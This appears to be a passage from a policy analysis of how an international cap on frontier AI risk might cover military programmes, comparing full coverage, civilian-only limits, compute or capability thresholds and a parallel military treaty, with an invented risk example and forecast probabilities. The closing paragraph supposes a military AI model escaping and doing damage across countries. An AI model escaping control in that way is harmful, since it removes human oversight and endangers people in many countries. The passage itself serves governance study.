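A limit on frontier AI risk could treat military work in at least four ways. The totals in the table use the invented example, with two military programmes that each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk unless the agreement restrains them.

| Scope | What happens to military programmes | Yearly total in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full coverage | Same cap and similar checks as companies | 0.1 in 1,000 |
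| Civilian-only limit | Exempt | 2.08 in 1,000 |
| Limit triggered by capability or computing power | Covered if they cross the threshold | 0.1 in 1,000 if both cross it, 1.09 if one stays below |
| Civilian limit with a parallel military agreement | Separate rules, perhaps with a looser cap | 0.28 in 1,000 if the military cap is 1 in 10,000 |

Full coverage would apply the limit to every developer and restrict how governments use dangerous models as well as how they train them. However, the governments whose programmes matter most may refuse to sign, or may sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters can answer that frontier AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-class chips. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what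 its chips are doing, and a government may have to let foreign inspectors in to prove that to other countries.

Governments would accept a civilian-only limit most readily, and it could still do a lot of good if companies train nearly all frontier models. The strongest objection is that it could become useless just when it is needed. If AI turns out to be decisive in war, governments will want to take over the most advanced projects, and the treaty will no longer cover the ones they take over. A narrower exclusion would reduce this problem. It could exempt an army's use of a model but keep the developer under the cap, much as the AI Act probably does when a company sells its public model to a defence ministry.

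A limit triggered by computing power doesn't need to mention the military. If nobody may train a model with more than a certain number of operations, the rule applies to an air force as well as a start-up, and nobody has to decide whether a dual-use model is military. The test-ban treaty similarly prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, whatever its purpose. An army could still use existing models and train small ones, which should make the rule easier to accept than full coverage of military AI.

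The objection to a computing threshold is that it measures danger badly and gets worse over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a military laboratory could match the capability of a 10²⁴ run with about one eightieth of the computing power, far below the limit.

Concealment is a problem even without such progress. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days, and according to the draft's commentary, it is unclear whether anyone could find a cluster that small. At the draft's 2025 prices, those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which any major defence ministry could afford. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger, so secret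 clusters are a bigger threat to a low threshold than to one near the scale of the largest recent models.

A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely. It might, for example, cover any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. But Scher and colleagues note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer might discover only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold. Testing would also be hardest for the models that mattered most, because an army that built a model for cyberattacks would be reluctant to let a rival measure how good it was.

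The last option is to limit companies in one treaty and armed forces in another. The military treaty could have fewer parties, its own inspectors and stricter secrecy. Its cap might be looser, but in the example even a cap ten times looser would reduce the total from 2.08 to 0.28 in 1,000.

The danger is that governments never conclude the second agreement. They left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on even a partial limit, a ceiling of 150 kilotons, until 1974. A comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force. Two agreements would also need a rule for models that a company transfers to an army. If each treaty left those models to the other, the company could finish the dangerous part of its work without being bound by either.

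A computing threshold looks like the most promising starting point because it avoids arguments about purpose and leaves most military uses unrestricted. It would need regular revision and probably separate inspection rules for military sites. Those rules could amount to a parallel agreement, so a threshold and a parallel agreement combine fairly well.

### What would change the forecast

If the United States and China agree on a binding limit on frontier AI, there is perhaps a 90% chance that it will include some special treatment for military or intelligence work, such as lighter inspections. The chance of a complete exclusion depends on the kind of negotiation. It might be 70% in talks about regulating companies, since the AI Act and the Convention both came from such talks. In arms-control talks, 25% seems more reasonable, because a treaty that ignored the other side's military would offer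 each government little. These are rough judgements, and someone who put less weight on the arms-control precedents could defend higher figures.

Several developments would make a complete exclusion more likely:

- A government moves frontier training into its own laboratories or onto classified sites.
- The United States adopts legislation on frontier developers that exempts defence work, and its negotiators then ask other countries to match it. That would repeat what the EU did with the AI Act and the Convention.
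- An early treaty draft defines its scope by purpose, with words such as "civilian" or "commercial".
- Washington or Beijing declines to put Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement into writing.

The forecast should fall if the two governments publish a text on military AI, especially one that covers training. It should also fall if defence officials join the AI dialogue, or if either side uses the incident channel to report an accident in a military programme. A published test in which inspectors checked a sensitive data centre without learning its secrets should lower it a lot, because it would weaken the best practical argument for an exclusion. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that secure monitoring devices built into chips were two to five years away.

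A serious accident could make a limit on frontier AI more or less likely to cover military models. If a military model escaped and did visible damage in several countries, other governments would have a strong reason to demand that coverage. But the government responsible would have an equally strong reason to hide where the model came from, and under an exclusion it would have no duty to tell anyone.
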